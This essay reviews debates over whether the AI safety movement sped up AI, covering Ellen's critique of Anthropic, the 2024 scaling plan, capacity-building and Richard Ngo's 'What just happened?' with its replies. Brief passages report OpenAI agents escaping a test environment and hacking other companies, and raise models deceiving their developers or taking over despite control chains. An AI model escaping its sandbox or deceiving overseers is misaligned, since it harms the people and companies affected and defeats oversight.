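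Even critics of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* found parts of its history accurate. Ben Pace of Lightcone, who shared the essay on LessWrong, strongly disagreed with much of it but called it the best sociological account of the past decade's efforts that he had seen. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy agreed that the movement had achieved the opposite of its goals, and partly blamed incompetence, citing the failed attempt to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023. The commenter still wanted to slow AI down, to allow time to learn from accidents that did damage without killing everyone.

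### The case against Anthropic's founders

Later in 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who had supported research teams at the training programme AI Safety Camp, made a narrower accusation, calling the researchers who founded Anthropic "moderate accelerationists". He was describing their actions, not their intentions. He warned readers that his case was one-sided because Anthropic's staff had already argued the other side.

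Ellen began with GPT-2 and GPT-3, relying heavily on the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Dario Amodei had wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with people, so that his team could try RLHF on something more serious than a simulated figure doing backflips. His safety researchers worked with Alec Radford, who had built GPT-1, to train larger and larger models. For GPT-3, Amodei proposed using all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Several of Anthropic's future founders published the scaling laws in January 2020 and a description of GPT-3 later that year.

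Ellen disputes three justifications that people gave for this work:

- If OpenAI had not scaled up language models, someone else soon would have. Ellen replies that Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but its executives refused to concentrate its computing power on one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them.
- A careful team that got ahead could make its models safe before releasing them. Ellen replies that the team did not control releases. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 within months, and Amodei reportedly felt that Altman had misled him.
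- Using available chips early would prevent a sudden jump later. Ellen replies that using more chips also makes manufacturers produce more, so the stock of hardware keeps growing.

Ellen's remaining charges concern Anthropic itself. The company wrote in March 2023 that it did not wish to speed up AI capabilities. A month later, a leaked pitch to investors described plans for a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Ellen also objected to Anthropic's military contracts and to its lobbying against parts of SB 1047, a California safety bill that would have let the state sue companies over inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. He thought the company preferred to campaign about risks it could address without giving up much.

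Ellen guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and he credited Amodei's circle with removing most of the obstacles. The claim about Amodei's circle needs the most support. Google's hesitation does suggest that GPT-3 would have come later from anyone else. But Ellen acknowledged that Sutskever officially directed the scaling work, and according to Hao, Altman and Greg Brockman also wanted a large model. Without Amodei, OpenAI might still have scaled up its models, but more gradually. Hao also dates the start of the boom to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released well after Amodei's group had left.

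An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was an unreliable source on the company. The employee had no time to list the errors and relied partly on information that was not public, so readers could not judge the rebuttal. Another commenter reported that Moskovitz had sincerely believed Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. When the commenter raised this with Anthropic staff, some said it had never been an explicit commitment. At the least, the company had left one of its main early backers with a false impression on the issue he cared about most.

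The fullest defence came from a commenter who thought that having worried people at the front of the field was worth some acceleration. In 2023, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* had noted a near-consensus that anyone who feared AI should leave capabilities work. The commenter gave the familiar reply that this would slow the field only slightly and leave AGI to people who don't care about the danger. The commenter conceded that GPT-3 had clearly sped up AI with no direct benefit to safety, but was still glad it came early, because a later start would have meant a larger overhang of chips.

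Ellen asked how this accounted for the extra chips that the race itself had produced. The defender agreed that the race had increased the supply, but still expected an earlier start to mean a slower transition, with more time to study systems close to AGI. They disagreed more deeply about alignment. The defender thought engineers could make an AGI reliably safe in practice by working with real models, while Ellen believed nobody could keep a fully autonomous, self-modifying AI safe in the long run. Careful people gain nothing by working at the front of AI development if Ellen is right. If the defender is right, the benefit depends on how much they change what happens there, and the essay's examples of commitments that Anthropic later weakened are relevant evidence.

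### The plan of 2024 and what became of it

In April 2026 a researcher who had helped to write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies reviewed a more recent strategy. Under such a policy, a company promises to stop scaling up its models if tests reveal dangers it cannot manage. *Have we already lost?* (2026) sets out what its author had understood the plan to be in mid-2024:

1. Buy time, mainly through these voluntary promises. A less attractive alternative was for one company to get so far ahead that it could afford to spend months on safety.
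2. Build AI that could do research, and align or control it well enough to use. The methods did not have to work on a superintelligence, only on systems that might double or triple researchers' output.
3. Use that AI to solve the remaining technical and political problems.

The plan assumed that an immediate halt was impossible, that people could not solve alignment in time without AI's help, and that they could describe the problems clearly enough to hand them over to AI. The author thought people had put the least effort into this last step, which many hoped to improvise. The plan also led the community to invest heavily in Anthropic as a place to do research, a model for other companies' promises and a way to gain influence.

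Two years later the first step had largely failed. Most companies had adopted weaker policies than Anthropic's, many of which did not mention withdrawing a model, and Anthropic had loosened its own. Progress was so fast that the author could not rule out that programming would be almost completely automated by 2028. The more ambitious research programmes, including some in interpretability, had not produced a major success. The American government had turned against AI safety and antagonised allies whose help an international agreement would need.

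The plan's dependence on Anthropic had meanwhile grown. In the second part of *Have we already lost?*, the author estimated, without giving figures, that the company now employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and wrote that the community had no real independent existence outside it. If Anthropic is wrong about an important question, or if money and status distort its judgement, few people elsewhere could correct it. One reader called the claim an exaggeration, since many safety organisations have nothing to do with Anthropic. Another suggested that organisations far from the leading companies might exist but have little effect, which this reader found plausible for technical research, where the most worrying behaviour often appears only in large models, but false for policy and public opinion.

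One commenter on *Have we already lost?* objected to calling it the community's plan. The commenter called it "the Constellation Plan", after a research centre in Berkeley, and said that much of Lightcone's work had aimed to keep other plans possible. MIRI's campaign for a halt was certainly one of those other plans, so the failures of this plan do not count against everyone in AI safety.

*Have we already lost?* concluded that the answer was no. Its third part gave reasons for hope, including public distrust of AI companies, though mostly over jobs and electricity, and alignment methods that had kept working on stronger models than some people expected. Its author had also seen no attempts by AI systems to sabotage a lab's work. That evidence looked weaker within months, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked other companies.

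Another reason for hope was that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, which made it more plausible that a careful company could lead. Ellen had counted the same competitiveness as part of the harm. *Have we already lost?* reviews whether the plan worked but barely considers whether backing Anthropic had intensified the race and so used up the time the plan was meant to gain.

### The costs and the credits

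The main defence of the movement appeared in March 2026, in a discussion about capacity-building, which means recruiting and training people and founding organisations for them. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a staff member at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) encouraged people in ordinary safety jobs to do more of this, arguing that someone who brings several good researchers into the field can achieve more than one researcher working alone.

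A critic replied that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, products of earlier capacity-building. The critic was not sure that they should count, but thought that if they did, the whole effort had probably been "strongly net negative".

Oliver Habryka answered that anyone who blames the movement for the labs must count its benefits just as broadly. He cited its long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons and trying to solve the problem, and said it was one of the few places people turned to for ideas about what to do. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from the labs' acceleration of AI. In 2023 he had said he would feel better about a world without the three companies. He still found it "pretty plausible" that the balance was strongly negative, but he did not think this was obvious.

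Another participant agreed with Habryka and was more confident. This person doubted that without the movement AI would have come late enough for society to be much better prepared, and thought people would have faced the same danger "more blindly".

There is some evidence for the claimed benefits. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in AI safety, and over 60% named a specific recruitment or training project as among the most important influences on their career choice. The founder of ML4Good, a training programme, reports that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in AI safety, some of them in government agencies in Britain and the European Union. But these figures come from organisations that fund or run such projects, and a survey of people who stayed in AI safety leaves out anyone the same projects led into capabilities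 work.

### What a year of delay is worth

The two sides can agree on nearly every fact and still reach opposite verdicts. Suppose that the movement brought AGI forward by three years, and that everything it built raised the chance of a good outcome by 6 percentage points. Both numbers are invented. The account then looks like this:

| Costs | Credits |
|---|---|
| Helped to found, fund and staff the labs | Built a field of alignment research |
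| Scaled up language models and developed RLHF | Made officials and the public aware of the danger |
| Convinced ambitious people that AGI was possible | Trained people for government and safety organisations |
| If a year of delay is worth 1 point: 3 points | 6 points |
| If a year of delay is worth 4 points: 12 points | 6 points |

If each lost year is given the lower value, the movement did more good than harm, by 3 points. At the higher value, it did more harm than good, by 6. Good and harm balance at 2 points a year, which is the total credit divided by the number of years lost. That threshold would rise to 12 points if the movement sped AI up by only six months, and fall to 1.2 if it sped AI up by five years.

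People disagree widely about this value. Landau-Taylor put it near zero, or below zero if AGI was coming soon. The defender of the frontier labs also saw little gain in delay, because progress might be more abrupt afterward. A LessWrong commenter valued time much more. The commenter thought the field had done well for its size and mostly lacked time, and pointed out that the world had probably spent less on AI safety in twenty years than CERN, the European physics laboratory, spends in one.

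People who are pessimistic about alignment may still see little value in a short delay. Someone at Lightcone guessed that even with 100 years to build the right kind of research field, the chance of success would be about 25%. If that chance grew evenly, each year would add a quarter of a percentage point, and a three-year speedup would lower it by less than one point. Such pessimists tend to value a short delay mainly because it might lead to a much longer one. For them, the movement's worst effect may have been to create rich companies that oppose a long halt, and counting lost years misses that effect.

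The value of a year also depends on what the movement is compared with. If nobody had worried about AI, nobody would have used three extra years to prepare for it, so losing them would have mattered little. That comparison favours Habryka's defence. Ellen, however, wishes that the movement's members had studied and publicised the danger without scaling up GPT-3 or founding Anthropic. In that world, an active research field would have had the extra years, and each would have been worth far more. The defence is therefore strong against condemnation of the whole movement but much weaker against condemnation of particular decisions, unless the benefits depended on those decisions, as some did. 80,000 Hours, for example, attributes part of the field's growth to the surge of interest that advanced language models produced.

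Recruitment looks better by the same accounting today, because the AI industry is now so large. One commenter imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers, 1,000 safety researchers, and a training programme that adds 500 people to each group, increasing capabilities staff by 5% and safety staff by 50%. If progress depended only on the number of researchers, AGI that had been five years away would arrive about three months sooner, but safety researchers would have done about 43% more work by then. The example treats all researchers as equally productive, which was plainly untrue of the small group that built GPT-3.

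Habryka would judge such programmes by the incentives of the people they place, as well as by numbers. He expects harm from programmes that place people where they are rewarded for building stronger AI or for becoming powerful themselves, and good results from those that place people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening.

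## Richard Ngo's 2026 account of how alignment researchers advanced AI

Richard Ngo's series *What just happened?*, which he began publishing in the summer of 2026, is the most detailed examination of the movement so far by someone who took part. He writes that he cannot reliably judge whether speeding up AI was bad for the world, and he declines to estimate what a year of delay is worth, which any tally of harms and benefits would require. He is confident, however, that people who meant to advance alignment faster than capabilities did the reverse. He thinks that anyone who tends to achieve the opposite of their stated goals "can't be trusted with great power", and that the same is true of communities that fail to hold such people to account.

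Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, left in 2020 to do research at Cambridge, and went to OpenAI in 2021. He now works independently on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. He planned five posts and had published at least the first two by the end of August. Those two cover the early rationalists' search for prestigious allies and the history of the three leading labs. The other three were meant to cover the attempt to win over academic AI researchers, the fear that kept people quiet, and the mistakes he thinks the community is about to repeat. Some of his arguments depend on those later posts, including his full answer to people who justify racing as necessary to beat China.

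Ngo did not show the series to most of the people he names before publishing it, and he had a recent dispute with Geoffrey Irving, whom it criticises. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he described how Resolution, an alignment research organisation, offered him a job and then withdrew the offer because of his public political opinions. He had told Resolution about a politics course he ran, whose topics included racial differences in IQ, but Irving, who took part in the decision, was more worried about Ngo's tweets. Ngo reported all this openly, and said he had already raised his main worry about Resolution's research during the interviews. Even so, his judgement of Irving's motives deserves more caution than his account of what Irving built.

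### Why small contributions add up

Ngo uses the phrase "jumping down the slippery slope" to describe people who see an outcome as so nearly inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and who then contribute and become a major force in bringing it about. His central example is Altman's argument to Musk in 2015 that, since AI was coming anyway, Google should not be first. One commenter doubted that this was a mistake in reasoning and thought Altman had simply seen a chance to gain power. Ngo largely shares that view of Altman, but he thinks people in alignment followed the same pattern for other reasons, such as a need to save the world and a fear of running out of time to make a difference.

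He calls the result "pessimization", which means producing the opposite of one's stated goal. Like "optimising", the word refers to movement in a direction, so it doesn't imply that people bring about the worst possible outcome. Ngo's complaint is that alignment researchers pushed capabilities further ahead of alignment.

Ngo traces much of this to the habit of judging an action by its marginal effect, which means comparing the actual world with one in which a single person had acted differently. He thinks the habit grew as effective altruists entered the field. MIRI had relied on it less. In 2015 Nate Soares said MIRI's researchers asked what people would be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler.

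According to *What just happened?*, arguments of this kind are easy to distort. Events could have gone in so many other ways that a person can usually find one that makes the action look harmless by comparison, and money, status or a strong wish to matter will influence which one they choose. The comparison also treats other people's choices as fixed, even when those people are friends who reason in the same way.

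An example with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. Suppose three labs each have a chatbot ready, and all would prefer that no race began. If one lab holds back but another releases, the race starts one month later. If all three hold back, it starts 24 months later, when a less careful outsider catches up. Each lab values the money and influence from a release as much as six months of delay, so it holds back only if it expects that to delay the race by more than six months.

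| A lab's estimate of the chance that another will release | Delay it expects from holding back | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 months | Holds back |
| About 78% | 6 months | Has no preference |
| 90% | 3.3 months | Releases |

The last figure is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 24. If all three labs are 90% sure that another will release, all three release, and each turns out to be right about the others. Each can then truthfully say that holding back alone would have gained only a month. Those three estimates add up to three months, but together the labs gave up 24. If each lab had put the chance at 50%, all three would have waited, even with the same preferences.

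The problem gets worse as the number of labs grows. With three labs acting independently, a lab will release if it thinks each rival is more than about 53% likely to do so. With five, that threshold falls to about 32%, because any one of the four rivals could start the race. A race can therefore start even if no lab is reckless or expects any particular rival to be.

In this example, the labs' excuse would be sound if the outsider were only two months behind, because all three waiting together would delay the start of the race by just two months. Ngo's argument therefore depends on who the "someone else" was. For ChatGPT, he writes, the most likely alternatives were other researchers who said they were motivated by alignment and who also justified their work by saying that someone else would do it. He calls this a "colossal coordination failure".

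Ngo credits Anthropic with not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out, which is close to the case in which one lab waits and another releases. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the race. This supports the labs' belief that acting alone achieves little, but it also suggests what an agreement among a few friends might have achieved. Ngo doesn't say how long such an agreement would have held. He also disagrees with Karen Hao, the author of *Empire of AI*, who claims that large language models could only have come from OpenAI. He argues that someone else would eventually have built them because computing power kept getting cheaper.

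Ngo draws a moral conclusion that does not depend on a date. If two groups both do something harmful, and it would have happened even if either one had not taken part, he holds both responsible, because otherwise having an accomplice would clear everyone.

### The overhang as an all-purpose excuse

Ngo gives most attention to one form of marginal reasoning, the argument that faster progress now prevents a more dangerous jump later by using up an overhang. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had discussed overhangs by 2008, but only as background. People in AI safety later began citing them as a reason to speed up AI.

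Ngo's basic objection to overhang arguments is that things take time, so people who start earlier usually get further. Early progress can also make later progress faster. Christiano, who defended his work on RLHF partly by appeal to overhangs, had himself argued that AI would gradually speed up its own development. An overhang argument therefore needs some scarce input that will limit later progress whatever people do now.

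Ngo complains in *What just happened?* that the supposed bottleneck was always whatever nobody in AI safety had yet decided to work on. Some defended speeding up algorithms, others investment, and others public understanding of what AI could do. Some policy advocates worked to make it easier for AI researchers to get American visas. Several people in AI governance told him they were considering a Europe-wide AI project because they liked European values. He argues that few limits remain if each group removes one and relies on the rest.

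The supply of chips was the most plausible bottleneck, since factories take years to build. But according to figures Ngo cites, investment in AI made up 39% of the growth in America's real GDP in the first nine months of 2025, so demand was bringing enormous investment into hardware. Remmelt Ellen had made a similar point about GPT-3. Ngo adds that many safety researchers now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms explosively without needing more chips. If that is possible, limited hardware would not slow the most dangerous stage, and the earlier progress brought that stage closer. Ngo does not expect this himself, but he argues that people who do can no longer defend their earlier work in this way.

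This objection is strong against anyone who used the argument for every input at once, but weaker against someone who named one bottleneck and stuck to it. Ngo also concedes that nobody can rule out that a later start would have been worse. He describes how hard it was to doubt the argument from inside a lab. In 2022 or 2023, Altman told him that faster progress on algorithms would help with a possible overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman was planning to raise huge sums for new chip factories, which would add to the computing power that Altman had presented as a danger. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may instead have changed his mind. Ngo also writes that he himself had been "flinching away" from the possibility that he should stop taking Altman at his word.

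### OpenAI, from oversight research to ChatGPT

Ngo's history centres on Christiano because Christiano published his reasoning. He expected "prosaic AGI", built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and thought people should work out how to align it. He also predicted more gradual AI progress than Yudkowsky did. Ngo thinks both forecasts have proved correct.

Ngo thinks the research strategy was much weaker than the forecasts. Christiano contrasted aligning prosaic AI with gaining a deeper understanding of intelligence, which both he and MIRI seemed to value mainly as a way to build a safe AGI from scratch. Ngo thinks they overlooked a third possibility, that researchers might use such an understanding to align an AGI that someone else had built without it. That possibility is now his reason for working on agent foundations.

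By about 2018 three researchers had similar proposals for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided. Christiano proposed combining many AI systems that imitate people. Irving proposed having AI systems debate each other, and Jan Leike proposed using AI to help people judge the work of stronger AI. The engineering soon diverged from these proposals. The researchers used human feedback to train simple behaviours, then applied RLHF to language models, and ended up with InstructGPT. Ngo sees little difference between this work and what a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done. He knows of two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on oversight, and neither went very far.

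The same group disagreed about making the models larger. Amodei wanted larger models for safety research, and Ngo understands that he also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Irving, who supported him, told Sebastian Mallaby, the historian of DeepMind, that the team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions and decided, "let's just make the language models stronger".

Mallaby wrote that Christiano had favoured aggressive scaling along with Amodei and Irving, but Christiano told Ngo years later that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Based on that account, Ngo understands that Christiano opposed Amodei's strategy inside OpenAI. If that account is accurate, the most influential alignment researcher at OpenAI disagreed with the company's most consequential project, and people outside heard nothing about it. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's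 time there, only an endorsement of its safety team. He argues that people therefore treated Christiano's good forecasts and evident thoughtfulness as support for OpenAI's strategy. Ngo adds that he and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI behaved no better.

*What just happened?* is most useful on how research became a product, because Ngo was at OpenAI at the time. In 2021 John Schulman, who had worked there from the beginning, was developing WebGPT, which let a GPT model search the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as an alignment project, roughly on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest. The argument attracted several researchers who wanted to work on alignment, including Jacob Hilton, who published the 2022 defence of OpenAI.

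ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. A researcher who was on the team around that time described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. This overlap in people and code is better evidence of a link between safety research and ChatGPT than anything in the dispute over RLHF, but it doesn't show how much later a similar product would have appeared without them. Ngo doesn't clearly remember how the team justified the launch on safety grounds, and only supposes that they expected someone else to do it.

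### DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving

DeepMind paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2. Its most senior researchers had strong views about which scientific ideas would lead to AGI, and the few who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed that an AI would need some kind of body. Shane Legg had recently founded two teams there, one to work on AGI safety and another to work secretly on building AGI, which some of Ngo's friends at the company called the "danger team". The danger team trained AI systems to control figures in simulated worlds, and for a time developed a large game world called Gaia, where creatures would imitate evolution by hunting and eating one another. Ngo does not think anything came of it.

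Irving's move from OpenAI helped change DeepMind's direction. Mallaby writes that Irving knew some of OpenAI's unreleased models were more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He could not tell his new colleagues about them, but he urged DeepMind to do better. Irving also rewrote for them "Language Is Enough", a paper he had first written at OpenAI. Demis Hassabis thought language was of limited use to an AI with no experience of the physical world. Irving answered that people have that experience, and that their writing contains what they learned from it.

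In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Others took over the scaling, and Irving led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper described the work as improving alignment, but according to Ngo it was also important to the later development of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

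So a safety researcher brought both the case for language models and the method for making them usable from one leading lab to its main rival. How much time this saved DeepMind is less clear. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in the same year that work on Gopher began, and Hassabis would probably have noticed the results even if Irving had stayed at OpenAI.

Ngo is less fair about motives. Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's usual approach, reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards. Ngo replies that people who feared reinforcement learning should have been very reluctant to pioneer RLHF, which uses it. Alignment researchers at all three labs built language models and then added RLHF, which he takes as significant evidence that the safety argument was insincere. But a person could consistently fear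 an agent that learned everything from rewards in a simulated world and worry much less about adjusting a model that had learned mostly from human writing. His evidence shows that the argument did not limit what people built, which is a serious criticism even if they believed it.

### Anthropic's first assistants

Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, describes an attempt to train a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Anthropic's researchers wrote that general AI systems had not been available to study before, and that it was now time to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo objects that they were inventing an assistant to have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer. That assistant was a predecessor of Claude. In a second paper, Anthropic applied RLHF to it, much as OpenAI did with InstructGPT and DeepMind did with Sparrow.

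Researchers need access to a new kind of system to study it, so building an assistant was not an absurd way to study alignment. But the argument that safety research needs stronger models has no stopping point, because each new model makes the last one look inadequate. Christiano and others had defended RLHF as a first step towards better oversight. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. Anthropic instead had AI systems do more of the checking, first by replacing some of the human feedback and then by helping to write tests and search for faults. Ngo suspects that Anthropic now relies on these systems too much to know reliably whether its current models are deceiving it.

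Ngo also objects to the word "harmless". He argues that the early papers used it largely to mean politically acceptable, and that work on what a chatbot may say came to be called safety. This complaint is separate from the one about acceleration, and readers who do not share his politics can reject it and still accept the rest of his history. But it helps explain why he thinks "alignment research" no longer describes one kind of work. By 2026, he writes, the phrase could cover making a product more useful, restricting its opinions or studying how to control a superintelligence.

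Ngo's sharpest criticism of Amodei is that Anthropic is now racing to solve a problem Amodei helped create by racing on OpenAI's behalf. Ngo also accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws paper, but withdrew that claim after readers pointed him to more evidence. The withdrawal doesn't affect his account of GPT-3, but it removes an example he had used to argue that the people with the most power were the least willing to sacrifice anything.

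### What Ngo wants people to do

Ngo still believes the alignment problem is real and that most progress on it comes from people close to the community. But he no longer thinks promoting "alignment research" in general is defensible. In *What just happened?* he writes that the community has "lost any moral right to try to gain power on altruistic grounds". He prefers the movement for a pause, mainly because its members have shown courage, though he thinks they haven't considered carefully enough how a pause might concentrate power.

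Ngo compares an argument about marginal effects to an adviser's promise to invest in a stock market bubble and sell before it bursts. The adviser might be right, but most people who think they can do this are wrong, and their purchases make the bubble bigger. He recommends making decisions as if choosing for a much wider group. Other people may copy a decision or reason their way to the same one, and the decision also helps set the field's standards. He also thinks it is more dangerous to underestimate one's influence than to overestimate it. Someone who followed this rule would be less likely to join an unethical organisation in the hope of limiting the harm, or to race "because we're the good guys".

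In the example of the three labs, each would then compare 24 months of delay with a benefit worth six months, and hold back. The rule works well if the others follow it too, but a lab that follows it alone gives up the benefit and gains only one month. Jaan Tallinn had accepted a similar principle when he discussed his investment in Anthropic, and Wei Dai had doubted that one person's choice is much evidence of another's. Ngo answers partly that people should apply the rule too often rather than too seldom, because even when they lose something by it, others will have more reason to trust them.

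He also wants people to state their "cruxes" (the beliefs on which a decision depends) in public, and then to admit when events disprove those beliefs or announce that their reasons have changed. He wants individuals to do this in their own names, because nobody feels responsible for a group statement. Ngo argues that if Amodei had said publicly that he intended Anthropic not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company began advancing them. When he wrote, Ngo knew of no Anthropic employee who had publicly resigned over the change.

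His last standard is a willingness to give up money, prestige or power. He praises MIRI for its secrecy. He also praises an independent researcher known as Janus, who knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became widespread. The technique improves a language model's answers by having it write out its reasoning. As Ngo understands it, Janus avoided publicising it for fear of speeding up AI. He gives Christiano and Irving limited credit for leaving the labs to work in government, since they exchanged one kind of power for another. He distinguishes integrity from altruism, which Sam Bankman-Fried claimed to have a great deal of, and considers criticising powerful people better evidence of integrity than donating money.

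Readers asked how far to take this. One, who admitted to having jumped down slippery slopes, wondered whether people should stop using ChatGPT, or publicly dismiss superintelligence as hype to try to burst the AI bubble. Another thought a five-year-old could answer most such questions: tell the truth, don't speed up capabilities, and don't found companies that do. But a third pointed out that people can bend moral rules as easily as forecasts, by choosing whichever interpretation suits them. Someone replied that a community's rules are at least harder to change than its predictions, since a person who breaks a known rule has to explain why, while a person who wants to join a lab can always say new evidence changed their mind.

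Ngo also wants the field's leaders to examine their own records. He gives Christiano some credit for his retrospective on RLHF but finds it defensive. He writes that Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and others with great influence have published almost nothing similar, and he hopes the series will prompt some of them to write their own retrospectives.

### Whether the founders had a better approach

Ngo contrasts the labs with the early rationalist community, which he calls "a beacon of intellectual clarity". Its members could take a simple but unfamiliar idea about AGI seriously and build on it when most academics would not. He says the decline began when they sought support from prestigious people and adjusted their ideas to suit those people.

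Wei Dai thought this was too lenient on the founders. Dai wrote that Ngo had criticised Karnofsky for eight years of misjudging AGI, but had not mentioned that MIRI spent a comparable time planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Dai believes that people in general, including those Ngo admires, are very bad at strategy and philosophy. If so, removing the bad incentives would not be enough, because sincere and independent people would still make disastrous plans.

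Ngo later returned to the comment and found it frustrating, writing that it did not engage with his specific claims and came close to an argument for doubting everything. Dai answered that the same scepticism had led him to oppose MIRI's plan when most of LessWrong supported it, and to turn down the chance to invest in Anthropic. This is a good reply because his scepticism led him to definite and unpopular decisions. It also exposes a weakness in Ngo's remedies. They would make people more honest about what they are doing, but Yudkowsky had been quite open about wanting to build a superintelligence.

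Others questioned the research Ngo would replace alignment engineering with. He wants deep scientific theories of intelligence, comparable to Newton's physics, and considers agent foundations the only part of the field that is reliably good to promote. An early contributor to agent foundations replied that it was an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems people were building. Another reader argued that science often follows engineering, as the theory of heat followed the steam engine. Someone pointed out that James Watt's improved engine had relied on Joseph Black's research into heat, but agreed that the science and the engineering had depended on each other.

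The more serious objection is that a good theory of intelligence would also help people build stronger AI. Ngo has intuitions about why it would help alignment more, but he acknowledged that his argument still had a "deep gap" he needed to fill. The researchers he criticises had the same kind of intuitions about their own work. His position is better than theirs in one respect, because agent foundations has not yet produced anything resembling ChatGPT, but the field has not been close enough to practical use to face the same test.

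### Whether anyone could have done better

Another commenter proposed a simpler explanation for pessimization. The commenter argued that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. On this view, a movement could have reasoned well and still advanced capabilities far more than alignment. It would be unclear that anyone had made a mistake unless critics could describe a realistic alternative that would have advanced alignment more relative to capabilities.

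This reply explains a good deal about the lopsided results, but less about the choices behind them. People could have discovered that alignment was difficult without proposing to use 10,000 chips for GPT-3 or urging DeepMind to catch up with OpenAI. And if they could have foreseen that capabilities would be easier to advance, they had a reason to avoid work that advanced both. The reply does weaken Ngo's claim about trust, since a bad result alone doesn't show that the people responsible reasoned badly or dishonestly. He needs the evidence of shifting justifications to show that, and this evidence is strongest for overhangs.

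Some readers thought the bargain had been worthwhile. One wrote that many of the people Ngo wanted to persuade believed it was good that Anthropic existed, because it had probably done more alignment research than whichever company would otherwise have taken its place, and it might support efforts to pause. Ngo answered that this reasoning can be circular. Altruistic people decide that they should have more power, then judge their success by how much they have gained. When the time comes to give some up, they conclude that the world would suffer if they lost it. He said he would feel much better about Anthropic if it had made a scientific breakthrough in alignment.

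Dai pointed out that religions and political movements have fallen into the same circle without reasoning about consequences, so the cause may be overconfidence in one's own goodness. Both sides could cite events from that autumn. Amodei called for slower development and delayed Anthropic's training, as the defender had hoped. But he still rejected a pause, and a company that fears being overtaken by authoritarian states will find it hard to give up its lead.

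In a long reply to *What just happened?*, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team objected that good science does not restrict which questions people may ask, as a rule against anything useful to capabilities would. Ngo said he did not want such a rule. He welcomed some research that helped capabilities, if people did it to understand something surprising rather than to make the next model work.

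The two then discussed how Anthropic's approach might succeed, and the team leader described a chain in which each generation of AI must stay under control. Ngo thought this had a dangerous flaw, because developers have no reliable signal of how close a system is to taking over, so the plan would seem to be working until it failed. He compared the developers to a British governor of colonial India, who kept control over a far larger population only because it remained divided. He suggested watching whether AI systems were gaining more power for themselves than people gained by using them, though he admitted it was hard to say what would count. By the end, the team leader had restated one of Ngo's concerns in a form he could take seriously, namely that even useful safety research might do harm if it lent credibility to everything else people did in the name of AI safety.

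### Why restraint earns no credit

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, mostly agreed with Ngo's history but thought his remedies were harder to follow than Ngo realised. At its first retreat, in early 2023, the group discussed several ways to get more out of existing language models, including giving them somewhere to work through a problem, as a person uses pen and paper, and building software around them to help them act as agents. These looked like easy ways to advance capabilities, so the group published nothing about them and went back to theory.

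Kulveit wrote that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken." He thought that if the group had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead it struggled to keep staff and raise money. Its funding improved in 2026, but he did not think this changed the argument.

He noticed the same problem in Ngo's examples of integrity. Daniel Kokotajlo became well known by leaving OpenAI and warning the public about it. If he had been more far-sighted, he might never have joined, and then hardly anyone would have listened to him. Kulveit remarked that the point applies to Ngo too, and Ngo acknowledged it. Part of Ngo's audience and his financial independence came from working at the labs he criticises, and he said this should make people more sceptical of him and of the strategies he recommends.

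John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, accepted Kulveit's facts but thought his comment was "missing a mood". Wentworth believed he could earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, but wanted to stay alive much more than he wanted a few million dollars. In his version of the story, Kulveit's group had trouble with staff and funding but at least did not make everyone die sooner. He conceded that a risky compromise is sometimes right, but argued that anyone who starts to consider one without feeling how bad it would be is probably looking for an excuse to do something prestigious and well paid.

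Kulveit replied that most people cannot keep this up. He said their beliefs shift until the profitable choice seems harmless or even helpful, and that they rarely decide to help kill everyone for money. Clever people, in his view, just find more sophisticated justifications. Those who resist often do so by letting fear of doom suppress all their other desires, which he considered unhealthy and bad for original research. He would rather change the rewards than rely on self-sacrifice. Wentworth said he had trained himself to recognise the pull of conventional status as a trap, but admitted that people seem to need to learn this from painful experience.

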